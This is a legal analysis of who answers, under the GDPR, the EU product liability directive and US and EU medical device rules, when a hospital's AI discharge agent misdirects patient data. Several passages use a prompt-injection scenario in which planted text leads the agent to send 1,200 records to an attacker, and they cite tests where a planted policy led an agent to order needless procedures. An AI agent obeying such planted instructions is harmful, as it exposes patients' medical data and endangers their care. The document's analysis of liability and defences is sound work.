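Under Article 28, a hospital may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. The contract must limit the processor to documented instructions, require security measures and allow audits. The processor must warn the hospital if it thinks an instruction is unlawful. It also needs the hospital's written authorisation to bring in a sub-processor. If that authorisation is general, the processor must announce any change of sub-processor so that the hospital can object. The processor must impose the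 same data protection obligations on the sub-processor, and it stays liable to the hospital for the sub-processor's failures. If the messaging service misroutes the referrals in cause 3, the hospital can therefore hold the fine-tuner liable under their contract, even though the fine-tuner addressed every message correctly.

Signed documents may not be enough to show that the hospital chose well. Depending on the impact on patients, the AEPD expects controllers to gather further evidence, for instance by running tests and studying incidents that other controllers have reported. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a supplier's figures for the model alone would be weak evidence. A hospital would learn more by testing the product it plans to use, with its own settings and a few planted instructions.

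Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to provide appropriate security, so a regulator can pursue the fine-tuner directly for weak defences against prompt injection. The hospital must still protect data that leave its premises. In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Ireland's public health service €645,000 over paper records held in its external storage facilities.

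The hospital, as controller, is also responsible for reporting breaches. A processor must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay. The hospital must normally report it to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and must tell patients if the risk to them is high. HIPAA allows up to 60 days for comparable notices.

### The British regulator's view

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with the same basic roles of controller and processor. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026, but did not intend it as guidance or as formal regulatory expectations, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. A hospital could not rely on the report as a defence, and the ICO could not fine a hospital simply for departing from it.

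In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO writes that agents are not legal entities and should not be treated as such, "even if organisations using agentic AI may seek to blame it for errors". It accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control what an agent does, but they still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. The ICO also expects suppliers to practise good governance before a sale and to make sure their systems suit the customer's tasks.

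The report is less definite about how responsibility divides between companies. The ICO lists the difficulty of identifying controllers and processors along the supply chain among the new risks from agents, but does not resolve it. In October 2026 it asked for evidence by 20 November on several themes, including who counts as the controller. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that same month that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

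### When a controller answers for its processor

The Vilnius court also asked whether a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor did. The Court of Justice held that it can, because a controller is responsible for processing that others carry out on its behalf. The regulator must also show that the controller acted intentionally or negligently.

The Court set three exceptions. The controller does not answer for a processor that:

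- processed the data for its own purposes
- processed them in a way incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements that the controller had set
- processed them in such a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented

In each of these situations, Article 28(10) makes the processor the controller for that processing, so the responsibility passes to the processor.

The exceptions are easy to apply when the fine-tuner's staff make a deliberate choice. If they sell the patients' medication lists to a drug company, they are acting for the fine-tuner's own purposes. If the contract limits referrals to 40 approved home-care companies and the fine-tuner's engineers switch off that limit to clear a backlog, they have departed from the hospital's arrangements. If staff post referrals on a public web page for providers to bid on, nobody could reasonably think the hospital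 had agreed, even if the contract never mentioned web pages.

### If the agent does what nobody instructed

An agent can break the hospital's rules without anyone at the companies intending it to. If it writes to a stranger, the hospital could try to avoid a fine by relying on the second or third exception.

The exceptions do not apply to a hospital that runs the agent itself on its own machines with no outside company handling the data, because they cover only the conduct of a processor, which must be a person or an organisation. The software is the hospital's own means of processing, so the hospital is responsible for what the software does with the data, provided the requirement of fault is met.

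If the fine-tuner hosts the agent, the hospital has a serious argument that an exception applies. Suppose the contract limits referrals to the 40 approved companies, but the agent obeys planted text and sends 1,200 records to someone else. The fine-tuner's servers have then processed the data in a way that conflicts with the hospital's detailed arrangements. The Court defined the second exception by how the processor handled the data, and did not say that anyone at the processor must have intended the departure. The third exception seems to fit too, since no one could think the hospital had agreed to send its records to an attacker. The rule also rests on the idea that a processor acts on the controller's behalf, and it is hard to see how sending records to an attacker does that. The fine-tuner built the agent and is better placed than the hospital to stop it from following outsiders' instructions.

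The regulator could answer that this reading would leave little of the rule, because no controller instructs its processor to lose data or send them to the wrong person. If every departure from instructions counted, the hospital would escape responsibility in cause 3 because it had told the messaging service to deliver to one address and the service delivered to another. Controllers would then answer for their processors mainly when the instructions themselves were unlawful. The Court's reference to Article 28(10) also suggests a narrower reading, since that provision concerns a processor that determines purposes and means, which seems to describe a decision by the company. A fine-tuner whose product malfunctions has made no such decision, and in cause 4 the attacker determines the purpose.

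The regulator could add that the hospital had delegated the choice of recipient. The hospital deployed the agent because it could read a referral and decide what to do next without step-by-step orders. If the hospital instructed it only to "arrange suitable care after discharge", almost any message to a plausible care company would follow that instruction. The hospital would then struggle to show that the agent had acted outside the framework. It would also struggle to deny that it had consented if its logs had recorded messages to unapproved companies for months and nobody had acted.

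No regulator or court appears to have applied these exceptions to an AI agent. The narrower reading is more persuasive for ordinary errors. When the fine-tuner's product confuses two home-care companies, it is still doing the job the hospital gave it, though badly, and the error alone should not relieve the hospital of responsibility. Under cause 1, the hospital set no limit that the agent could have broken. Cause 4 is a closer case, which depends on how specific the hospital's limits were and whether the fine-tuner had agreed to enforce them. If the fine-tuner had promised a technical block on unapproved recipients and never built it, the hospital could point to a failure by the fine-tuner as well as by the software.

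Even if the hospital won this argument, it would avoid responsibility only for the fine-tuner's processing. The regulator could still examine the hospital's own conduct under Articles 24, 25, 28 and 32. It could ask why an agent that reads outside referrals could open 1,200 records, whether anyone had tested it against planted text, and why the hospital had accepted the fine-tuner's promise of a block without checking that it worked.

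## When do fines and compensation follow in Europe, and who pays?

A European regulator will often first hear of a disclosure from the hospital that made it. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the hospital to report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Few hospitals would know within three days how 1,200 records reached the wrong company, so the hospital may report what it knows and supply the rest in stages.

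Under the EDPB's guidance on breaches, a hospital is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. If a contractor made the mistake, the hospital normally becomes aware when the contractor tells it. The GDPR sets no fixed number of days for the contractor to do so. An agent might log a disclosure to the wrong recipient weeks before anyone reads the entry. The unread entry probably does not start the 72-hour notification period, but a hospital with no way to notice such entries would have trouble defending its security measures.

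In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The higher threshold would matter more to hospitals than the extra day. If a second home-care company received the referrals by mistake and deleted them unopened, the hospital might no longer have to report the breach. In August 2026 the proposal was still awaiting a parliamentary committee's decision and the 72-hour rule still applied, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The proposal is easy to confuse with a separate one on the AI Act, which the Commission published with it, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (2026).

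### Fines require fault

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), the Court of Justice also held in December 2023 that a fine requires intent or negligence. Berlin's data protection authority had fined a property company more than €14 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The company argued that German law required the authority to trace the breach to an identified manager. The Court ruled that a regulator can fine a company directly, without showing that any manager acted or knew about the breach. The regulator must show only that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it actually realised this.

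This makes it hard for a hospital to defend itself by pointing out that no employee chose the recipient. The regulator would look for negligence in how the hospital set up and supervised the agent. Negligence is easy to find under cause 1, where the agent could open any record and write to any address. If a hospital limited the agent's access, tested it with planted instructions and checked its messages, but the agent still improperly disclosed data once, the regulator might have no grounds for a fine.

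Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines. The limit is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the duties on security, contracts and breach notices. It rises to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the regulation's basic principles, which include keeping data confidential. Those principles bind controllers, so the same disclosure can expose a hospital to the higher limit and its fine-tuner, as a processor, only to the lower one. The percentages apply to the whole corporate group's turnover, so a small fine-tuner in a group with annual sales of €5 billion faces a limit of €100 million.

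Many European hospitals are public, and each country decides whether regulators can fine public bodies. In Spain, most public bodies that break the rules receive a formal reprimand instead of a fine. Ireland allows fines but generally caps them at €1 million for public bodies that do not compete with private firms. A regulator could therefore fine a private company that fine-tuned the agent's model for its part in a disclosure, but only reprimand the public hospital it worked for.

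### The fine on Advanced

Processors seldom faced fines in the GDPR's early years. In March 2025 Britain's ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a software supplier to the National Health Service. It was the regulator's first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR, according to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025).

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) says the attack began on the evening of 2 August 2022, when an intruder logged in to Staffplan, a product of Advanced's health and care subsidiary, with a username and password. The system did not ask for a second proof of identity. A few hours later the intruder gained control of the wider network, probably through a flaw called Zerologon, for which Microsoft had issued a patch two years earlier. The intruder copied about 19 gigabytes of data and then released ransomware.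 The data concerned 79,404 people and included medical records and, for 890 of them, instructions for getting into their homes.

Sixteen of Advanced's customers lost data, and about 658 lost access to products for 18 to 284 days. The ICO learned of the attack from news reports, because processors have no duty to notify it.

The ICO found that the subsidiary had been negligent in three ways. It had not regularly scanned its health systems for weaknesses, although Advanced did so on its corporate network. It had no reliable record of which patches it had installed. It had not extended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, to all its products, although it had a working version.

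Advanced said it had held back on authentication because it thought customers would resist the extra step. The ICO replied that this did not justify leaving out such a basic protection or failing to advise customers to use it. Advanced's contracts required customers to take their own security measures, but that did not reduce Advanced's responsibility.

The ICO fined Advanced £3,076,320. It started from the legal maximum of £8.7 million, took 65% of it for seriousness and 80% of the result for the group's size, which gave £4,524,000. It then deducted 15% for the company's response to the attack and 20% of the remainder because the company agreed to settle. The ICO had originally proposed £6.09 million. Advanced put its costs of dealing with the incident at more than £21 million, almost seven times the fine.

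Suppose a fine-tuner's product can hold messages to new recipients until a nurse approves them, but the fine-tuner leaves this setting off because hospitals complain about the delay. Under the ICO's reasoning in the Advanced case, those complaints would not excuse the fine-tuner. However, the ICO faulted Advanced for neglecting measures that the industry had regarded as standard for years. No defence against prompt injection is as well established as security patching, so a regulator would find it harder to say exactly what a careful fine-tuner should have done.

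### What patients must prove

Article 82 of the GDPR gives patients a right to compensation for material damage, such as lost wages, and non-material damage, such as distress. This right is separate from any fine. A claim requires a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between the two.

The Court of Justice set out these conditions in 2023 in a case about Austria's postal service (C-300/21). The service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings. One man was offended to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, and he claimed €1,000, although the service had not passed his result to anyone. The Court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. But it rejected the Austrian rule that distress must reach a certain level of seriousness to count. A patient can therefore claim for minor distress if she can prove the distress and that the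 breach caused it.

Later that year the Court accepted that fear of data misuse can be damage even if no misuse has happened (C-340/21). Hackers had taken data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one of those people claimed about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse hers. The national court must check that such a fear is well founded in the circumstances.

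A 2024 ruling limits these claims and could decide many of them under causes 2 and 3. An electronics shop in Germany gave a customer's paperwork, including his income and bank details, to someone who had jumped the queue. Staff recovered it within about half an hour. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), the Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage if the wrong recipient never learned what the documents contained. If the wrong home-care company deleted the referrals unopened, most patients would probably receive no compensation. An American patient's claim in the same situation could also fail for lack of standing.

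Patients have a better case if someone did read the message. In a 2025 case about a bank that had sent a message about a job applicant's pay to one of his former colleagues (C-655/23), the Court held that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the person shows that he feels it and that the breach caused it. Patients whose diagnoses went to an attacker (cause 4) should have little trouble showing that their fears are well founded.

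National courts set the amount of compensation, which is often small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice saw no objection to awarding a Facebook user about €100 for the mere loss of control over scraped data. At that rate, all 1,200 patients would receive a total of €120,000. Medical records are more sensitive and might justify higher awards. A court cannot increase an award to punish an especially careless hospital, because the awards only compensate patients.

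### The hospital's defences

Each controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage the processing causes. To avoid liability, the hospital must prove that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

Under cause 4, the hospital would blame the person who planted the text. The tax agency made a similar argument about its hackers, and the Court held that an outsider's attack does not automatically excuse a controller. A successful attack also does not prove that the security was poor, so the judge must examine the measures, and the controller must prove that they were appropriate. This burden of proof helps patients considerably, because an American patient suing for negligence has to show what the hospital did wrong. A European hospital whose only protection was a written privacy instruction would probably fail to prove that its security was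 appropriate.

The hospital might also argue that it gave the agent clear rules and the agent disobeyed them. The Court rejected a comparable defence in 2024 in *juris* (C-741/21), where a legal database company kept sending advertising to a German lawyer after he had told it to stop. The company blamed an employee who had not followed instructions. The Court held that a controller must make sure its staff follow its instructions, and cannot escape liability simply by blaming an employee who did not. To avoid paying, the company would have to prove that no breach of its own duties had caused the damage.

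The ruling concerns people who work under a controller's authority, not software agents, but that difference is unlikely to help the hospital. If the hospital must answer for an employee who can decide to ignore an order, it has less excuse for software that it chose, configured and connected to its records.

Cause 3 gives the hospital its best chance of avoiding liability. The hospital could show that it chose a reputable messaging service, had a proper contract, checked the service's security and supplied the correct address. Patients would reply that the service was working on the hospital's behalf, and that a hospital can no more avoid liability by hiring a company than by blaming an employee. The Court has not decided whether carefully choosing and supervising a processor is enough, and national judges could reasonably disagree.

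### When the fine-tuner or tool provider pays

A processor has narrower liability than a controller and owes patients compensation only if it broke a GDPR duty aimed specifically at processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions.

The messaging service in cause 3 meets either test fairly easily, because it had poor security and delivered the referrals to an address that nobody had given it. Cause 2 is harder because the duty to keep data accurate falls on controllers. A fine-tuner whose product confused two home-care companies could therefore argue that it had broken no duty of its own. Patients would answer that the hospital had told it to write to the right company, but that answer is weaker if the instruction was only to find suitable care. A developer that only published its model's weights is usually not a processor and owes patients nothing under Article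 82.

If several parties are liable, each owes the patient the whole amount. A patient can sue the hospital alone and leave it to recover money from the others. She doesn't have to work out which company built the matching step.

### A worked example of recourse

Article 82(5) lets a party that has paid full compensation recover part of it from the other controllers and processors involved, in proportion to their responsibility. Suppose that under cause 4, a court awards €500 to each of the 400 patients, out of 1,200, who prove distress. The hospital pays the total of €200,000.

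The hospital then sues the fine-tuner and the messaging service. The court finds all three at fault. The hospital had let the agent open far more records than it needed, the fine-tuner had promised to block unapproved recipients and never did, and the messaging service had switched off an alert for bulk sending. With invented shares of 30%, 60% and 10%, the cost falls like this:

| Party | Share of responsibility | Final cost | Final cost if the fine-tuner is insolvent |
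|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 30% | €60,000 | €180,000 |
| Fine-tuner | 60% | €120,000 | €0 |
| Messaging service | 10% | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The last column applies if the hospital cannot pass on any of the fine-tuner's unpaid share. The GDPR does not cover this shortfall, and some national laws would divide it between the two solvent parties. The patients keep their compensation either way. If they had sued the fine-tuner first and it had paid, it could have recovered €60,000 from the hospital and €20,000 from the messaging service.

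An expert might also tell the court that a better model would have ignored the planted text. If the developer only published the model's weights, the hospital cannot use Article 82(5) to recover compensation from it, however much the developer contributed to the damage. The other three would have to share the whole €200,000, unless national law or a contract gave them another claim.

Recourse under Article 82(5) covers compensation only. If a regulator also fined the hospital, the hospital could not use it to recover the fine.

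### Injuries from defective software

The EU also has strict product liability, and the new version of its law expressly includes software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and it counts a company that develops an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from 9 December.

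The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes, but it does not cover leaks. The preamble distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data and says that privacy infringements "should not by themselves trigger liability". Patients who have suffered only a leak must therefore rely on the GDPR. The directive also would not apply if the agent deleted a patient's hospital record, because the hospital uses the record professionally.

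Psychological harm counts as personal injury if it is medically recognised. According to the preamble, this means medically certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. Ordinary worry about a leak does not qualify. But if a patient's psychiatric history reaches her employer, she loses her job, and a doctor diagnoses depression, she has a recognised injury. The words "by themselves" suggest that her claim should not be ruled out because the injury arose from a privacy breach.

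The fine-tuner would probably argue that its product was not defective. The directive defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the fine-tuner could say that misdirecting a message is a failure of confidentiality, not of safety. The patient could reply that exposing psychiatric records can foreseeably make someone ill, and that, according to the preamble, a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective. Her argument seems stronger for software built to handle medical records, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

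The woman with the new hip has a simpler claim if she fell because no nurse came. She must show that the defect caused her injury, but she doesn't have to show that the fine-tuner was careless.

### Which companies count as manufacturers

The parties' positions differ sharply from those under the GDPR, where the hospital is the easiest defendant:

| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
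| Fine-tuner | Liable as the manufacturer of the agent |
| Model developer | Liable as the maker of a component, if the model made the agent defective |
| Tool provider | Liable in the same way, if the agent needs the service for one of its functions and the fine-tuner agreed to the connection |
| Deploying hospital | Normally not liable, but it can become a manufacturer by building its own agent or substantially modifying one |

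A company still bears this liability if someone else wrote the software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money they lose. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, patients can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

A hospital would probably not become a manufacturer through its ordinary choices about access and recipients. It could become one if it retrained the model so that a scheduling product started choosing patients' care, provided the original maker had not foreseen the change and the change increased the risk.

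The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A fine-tuner that builds such a model into its product is liable for the model's defects, and patients cannot claim against whoever released the model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers open-weight models from commercial companies. It applies to software whose source code is openly shared, and a company may publish a model's weights while keeping its training code and data private. The company may also release the model to attract paying customers, which looks more like a commercial activity.

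Under cause 4, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured patient by blaming the attacker. Prompt injection is also too well known for the manufacturer to use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The preamble also makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a product it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. The model developer has a more promising defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. It could argue that the fine-tuner created the danger by letting a model read strangers' text and send records without approval.

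Patients must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence after an order to disclose it, or if the injury came from an obvious malfunction. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut each presumption.

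Companies liable for the same injury each owe the patient the full amount, and national law governs what they can recover from one another. They cannot limit what they owe the patient by contract. However, a small software company can persuade the manufacturer that uses its component to give up its right to recover money from the software company. A start-up that supplied the matching step might then owe the fine-tuner nothing, though the patient could still sue the start-up.

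### Where the new rules will apply

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. By late November, Slovakia had also finished, but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Nicolas wrote on 1 December in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that Germany's new law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

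A patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. A patient who lost money because of the delay might have a claim against the state.

The law will also vary somewhat between countries that have acted. Reed Smith notes that Finland will still not let manufacturers use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden also propose less demanding wording for the presumption in technically complex cases, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

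Agents already on the market stay under the old rules, which don't mention software. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a software update can be a substantial modification. If a hospital bought its discharge agent in 2025, a major update in 2027 might bring the agent under the new rules.

A patient suing the hospital over a physical injury will usually have to rely on national negligence law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in early 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

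## When is the agent a medical device, and what does that change?

Medical device law applies to products with a medical purpose and mainly regulates the companies that make them. The maker must design the product to be safe, often needs permission before selling it, and must deal with problems that appear later. Device law matters most for a fine-tuner that installs its agent on the hospital's machines and never sees a patient record. HIPAA and the GDPR apply to organisations that handle patient data, so they place few duties on such a company. If its agent is a medical device, however, the company must answer to a device regulator for how it built the agent.

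### Why intended purpose decides

In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) uses a similar test and adds purposes such as monitoring and predicting disease. Regulators infer intention from evidence such as labels, instructions and advertising. If a vendor advertises an agent as choosing treatments, a line in its terms saying that the output is for information only would therefore do little to keep the agent from being classed as a device.

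A developer that sells a language model for general use is normally not selling a medical device, even if doctors ask the model about their patients, but a fine-tuner that builds the same model into a product for choosing drugs may well be selling one.

Suppose a hospital ward uses three agents. One books patients' transport home, another drafts their discharge notes, and a third recommends treatment, such as which blood thinner a patient should take after a hip replacement.

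### The three agents in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded five categories of software from the definition of a medical device, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021). The categories are administrative support, healthy lifestyle software, electronic medical records, some software that transfers or displays data from devices, and some software that helps clinicians decide on care (clinical decision support).

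The transport agent provides administrative support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats such software as likely not a device in *Step 2* of its online guide for software makers.

The exclusion for electronic records probably covers the note-drafting agent if it turns a doctor's spoken comments into a note for the doctor to sign. It doesn't cover software that analyses a record to diagnose or treat the patient, so if the agent adds a suspected infection that nobody mentioned, its vendor would need the exemption for decision support instead.

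The treatment agent needs that exemption from the start. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the four conditions in the statute. It replaced a version from three weeks earlier, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Critics thought the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that the statute did not contain, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The current guidance is not binding, but it shows what FDA intends to enforce. To qualify for the exemption, the software must:

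- not process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment
- work from medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines
- support a health care professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software

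An agent that shows a doctor three suitable blood thinners, with the evidence for each, could meet all four conditions. If only one drug is suitable and the software otherwise qualifies, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. FDA gives the example of software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as referral to a spine surgeon, which a clinician then reviews. It would still regulate similar software for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient might need immediate treatment.

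An agent that acts without approval is unlikely to qualify for the exemption. If it orders the blood thinner itself, no professional receives a recommendation or can check the reasons for it. Adding an approval button may not be enough, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when in a hurry. FDA considers both the level of automation and the time pressure. The exemption also doesn't cover advice to patients and caregivers. An agent that phones a patient after discharge and recommends treatment for her swollen leg would meet the device definition, although under other policies, FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk software.

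The agent in the discharge example does both administrative and clinical work. It works out from the record that a patient needs physiotherapy, then sends the referral without a clinician's review. Deciding that the patient needs physiotherapy without that review looks like a treatment decision, so this function could be a device. If a doctor had already ordered the physiotherapy, finding a provider and sending the referral would be administration. When a product has several functions, FDA regulates only the device functions, though it can consider how the other functions affect them. The fine-tuner could therefore argue that the disclosure came from the matching or messaging function, which is not a device.

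### The same agents under Rule 11

The MDR has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software can be a device if its maker intends it to use a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses, even though it does not act on the body.

Rule 11 of the MDR sorts software devices into risk classes. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Most other software devices are class I. The maker of a device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products.

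A wrong choice of blood thinner can kill a patient, so a literal reading of Rule 11 would put the treatment agent in class III. EU guidance often places software in a lower class when it only informs a doctor's decision. Either way, an agent that is not subject to device rules in Pennsylvania may need a notified body's certificate in Germany.

| Agent | United States | EU device rules |
|---|---|---|
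| Books transport | Not a device | Not a device |
| Drafts notes | Usually not a device if it records what clinicians said and they review the note | Usually not a device, unless it interprets the patient's data for diagnosis or treatment |
| Recommends treatment | Exempt if it meets all four conditions; a device if it acts on its own recommendation | A device, normally class IIa or higher |

Agents permitted to make medical decisions alone still seem rare. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed agents that help analyse tissue samples and found none cleared for autonomous diagnosis, though pathology is only one field. Hospitals adopting agents for administrative work will mostly be using software that no device regulator has examined.

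### Security duties of the device maker

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for "cyber devices". These devices contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that attackers could exploit. An agent that reads outside referrals and sends messages would easily meet this description. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the company applying to sell the device must:

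- submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- provide updates and patches
- supply a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software components in the device

FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* explains that the company must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule and critical ones as soon as possible. This requirement is hard to apply to prompt injection, because no patch can fully fix it. The fine-tuner would have to limit the damage through the software around the model, for example by blocking messages to unapproved recipients, and could update those limits as new attacks appeared.

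The FDA's separate guidance on device cybersecurity covers confidentiality as well as safe operation. It recommends that makers identify likely attacks, test their defences and explain to customers how to run the device securely. A fine-tuner following this guidance should test its agent with planted referrals before applying to sell it.

These duties have a large gap. Section 524B applies to anyone who submits one of several kinds of application to FDA (U.S. Code, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*), but some low-risk devices need no application. Makers of decision support will not normally submit one either if FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for their type of product.

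Annex I of the EU's MDR requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of information security. They must also state in the instructions the minimum security measures that the device needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. If the fine-tuner's instructions require the hospital to restrict who the agent can write to, but the hospital lets it write to anyone, as in cause 1, the hospital will find it harder to blame the product.

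The MDR probably protects the confidentiality of patient records as well as the device's ability to work safely, because confidentiality is a basic part of information security and EU guidance on device cybersecurity treats it that way. A maker could still argue that the MDR covers only safe operation, and that an agent that recommends the right treatment has performed its medical function even if it also sends the patient's file to a third party. A regulator deciding which failures to pursue first would also have reason to put dangerous treatment ahead of a leak.

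### Does a leak trigger a report or a recall?

In the United States, a device maker must report to FDA if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it recurred. The maker usually has 30 days to report. A hospital must report deaths to FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days. A serious injury is one that threatens life, permanently damages the body or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

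The MDR requires makers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These are malfunctions and certain other problems that directly or indirectly led, or might lead, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health.

A pure data leak generally meets neither test. FDA's 2016 guidance on managing device security after sale expressly excludes the loss of confidential patient information from its definition of patient harm. Suppose that under cause 4 the agent sends each referral to the right nurse and a copy to the attacker. Every patient receives the planned care, so the device rules may not require a report, even though HIPAA or the GDPR would normally require the hospital to notify people of the leak.

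The result changes if the error interrupts care, as it could under cause 2, where missed injections or wound care might seriously harm some patients. If the matching function counts as part of the device, the fine-tuner may have to report the malfunction even if no one has been hurt, because it would probably injure someone if it happened again.

A leak can also reveal a more dangerous weakness, because an attacker who can make the agent copy records may also be able to make it change a treatment recommendation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a planted policy led an agent to order needless procedures. The maker would therefore have to investigate what else the attack could do before concluding that the leak was harmless under device law.

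Recall rules also depend on risks to health. US makers must report a correction or removal to FDA within 10 working days if they made it to reduce a health risk, and a software patch can count as a correction. FDA can order a recall only when a device would probably cause serious harm to health or death. The MDR's closest equivalent is an action a maker takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident. A fine-tuner that patches its agent only to stop a data leak may therefore not have to report the patch under either system.

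### Who becomes the manufacturer?

The company that designs a device and sells it under its own name is normally the manufacturer. In the discharge example, that company is the fine-tuner, even though another company trained the model. In the United States, FDA's quality rules do not apply to a company that only makes components, so the agency would expect the fine-tuner to check that the model is suitable. A developer that advertised its general-purpose model for treating patients could also become a manufacturer.

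A hospital may become the manufacturer if it gives the product a new medical purpose, but not by using settings that the maker provided. In the EU, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties. Suppose the hospital buys the transport agent and rewrites its instructions so that it also chooses patients' medication. The rule does not strictly apply, because the transport agent was never a device, but the hospital has in effect created a device for its own use.

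Hospitals that make devices for their own patients can avoid most of the MDR's rules, but the devices must still meet the safety and security requirements in Annex I. Among other conditions, the hospital must not transfer the device to another legal entity, and it must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The last condition could be hard to meet once companies sell certified agents for the same task.

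The FDA generally does not treat practitioners as manufacturers when they create or alter software only for their own practice. It is less clear how far this policy protects a large hospital that builds an agent and runs it across 18 sites. A company that significantly changes the performance, safety or intended use of another company's finished device can take on a manufacturer's duties. So a company that retrains a certified treatment agent for a new group of patients cannot assume the original maker remains solely responsible.

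### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the discharge example, the fine-tuner is usually the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

AI devices are generally high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess them. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that only a narrow group of self-certified devices, such as some class I devices, may fall outside the category. So the treatment agent would normally be high-risk, and the transport agent normally would not.

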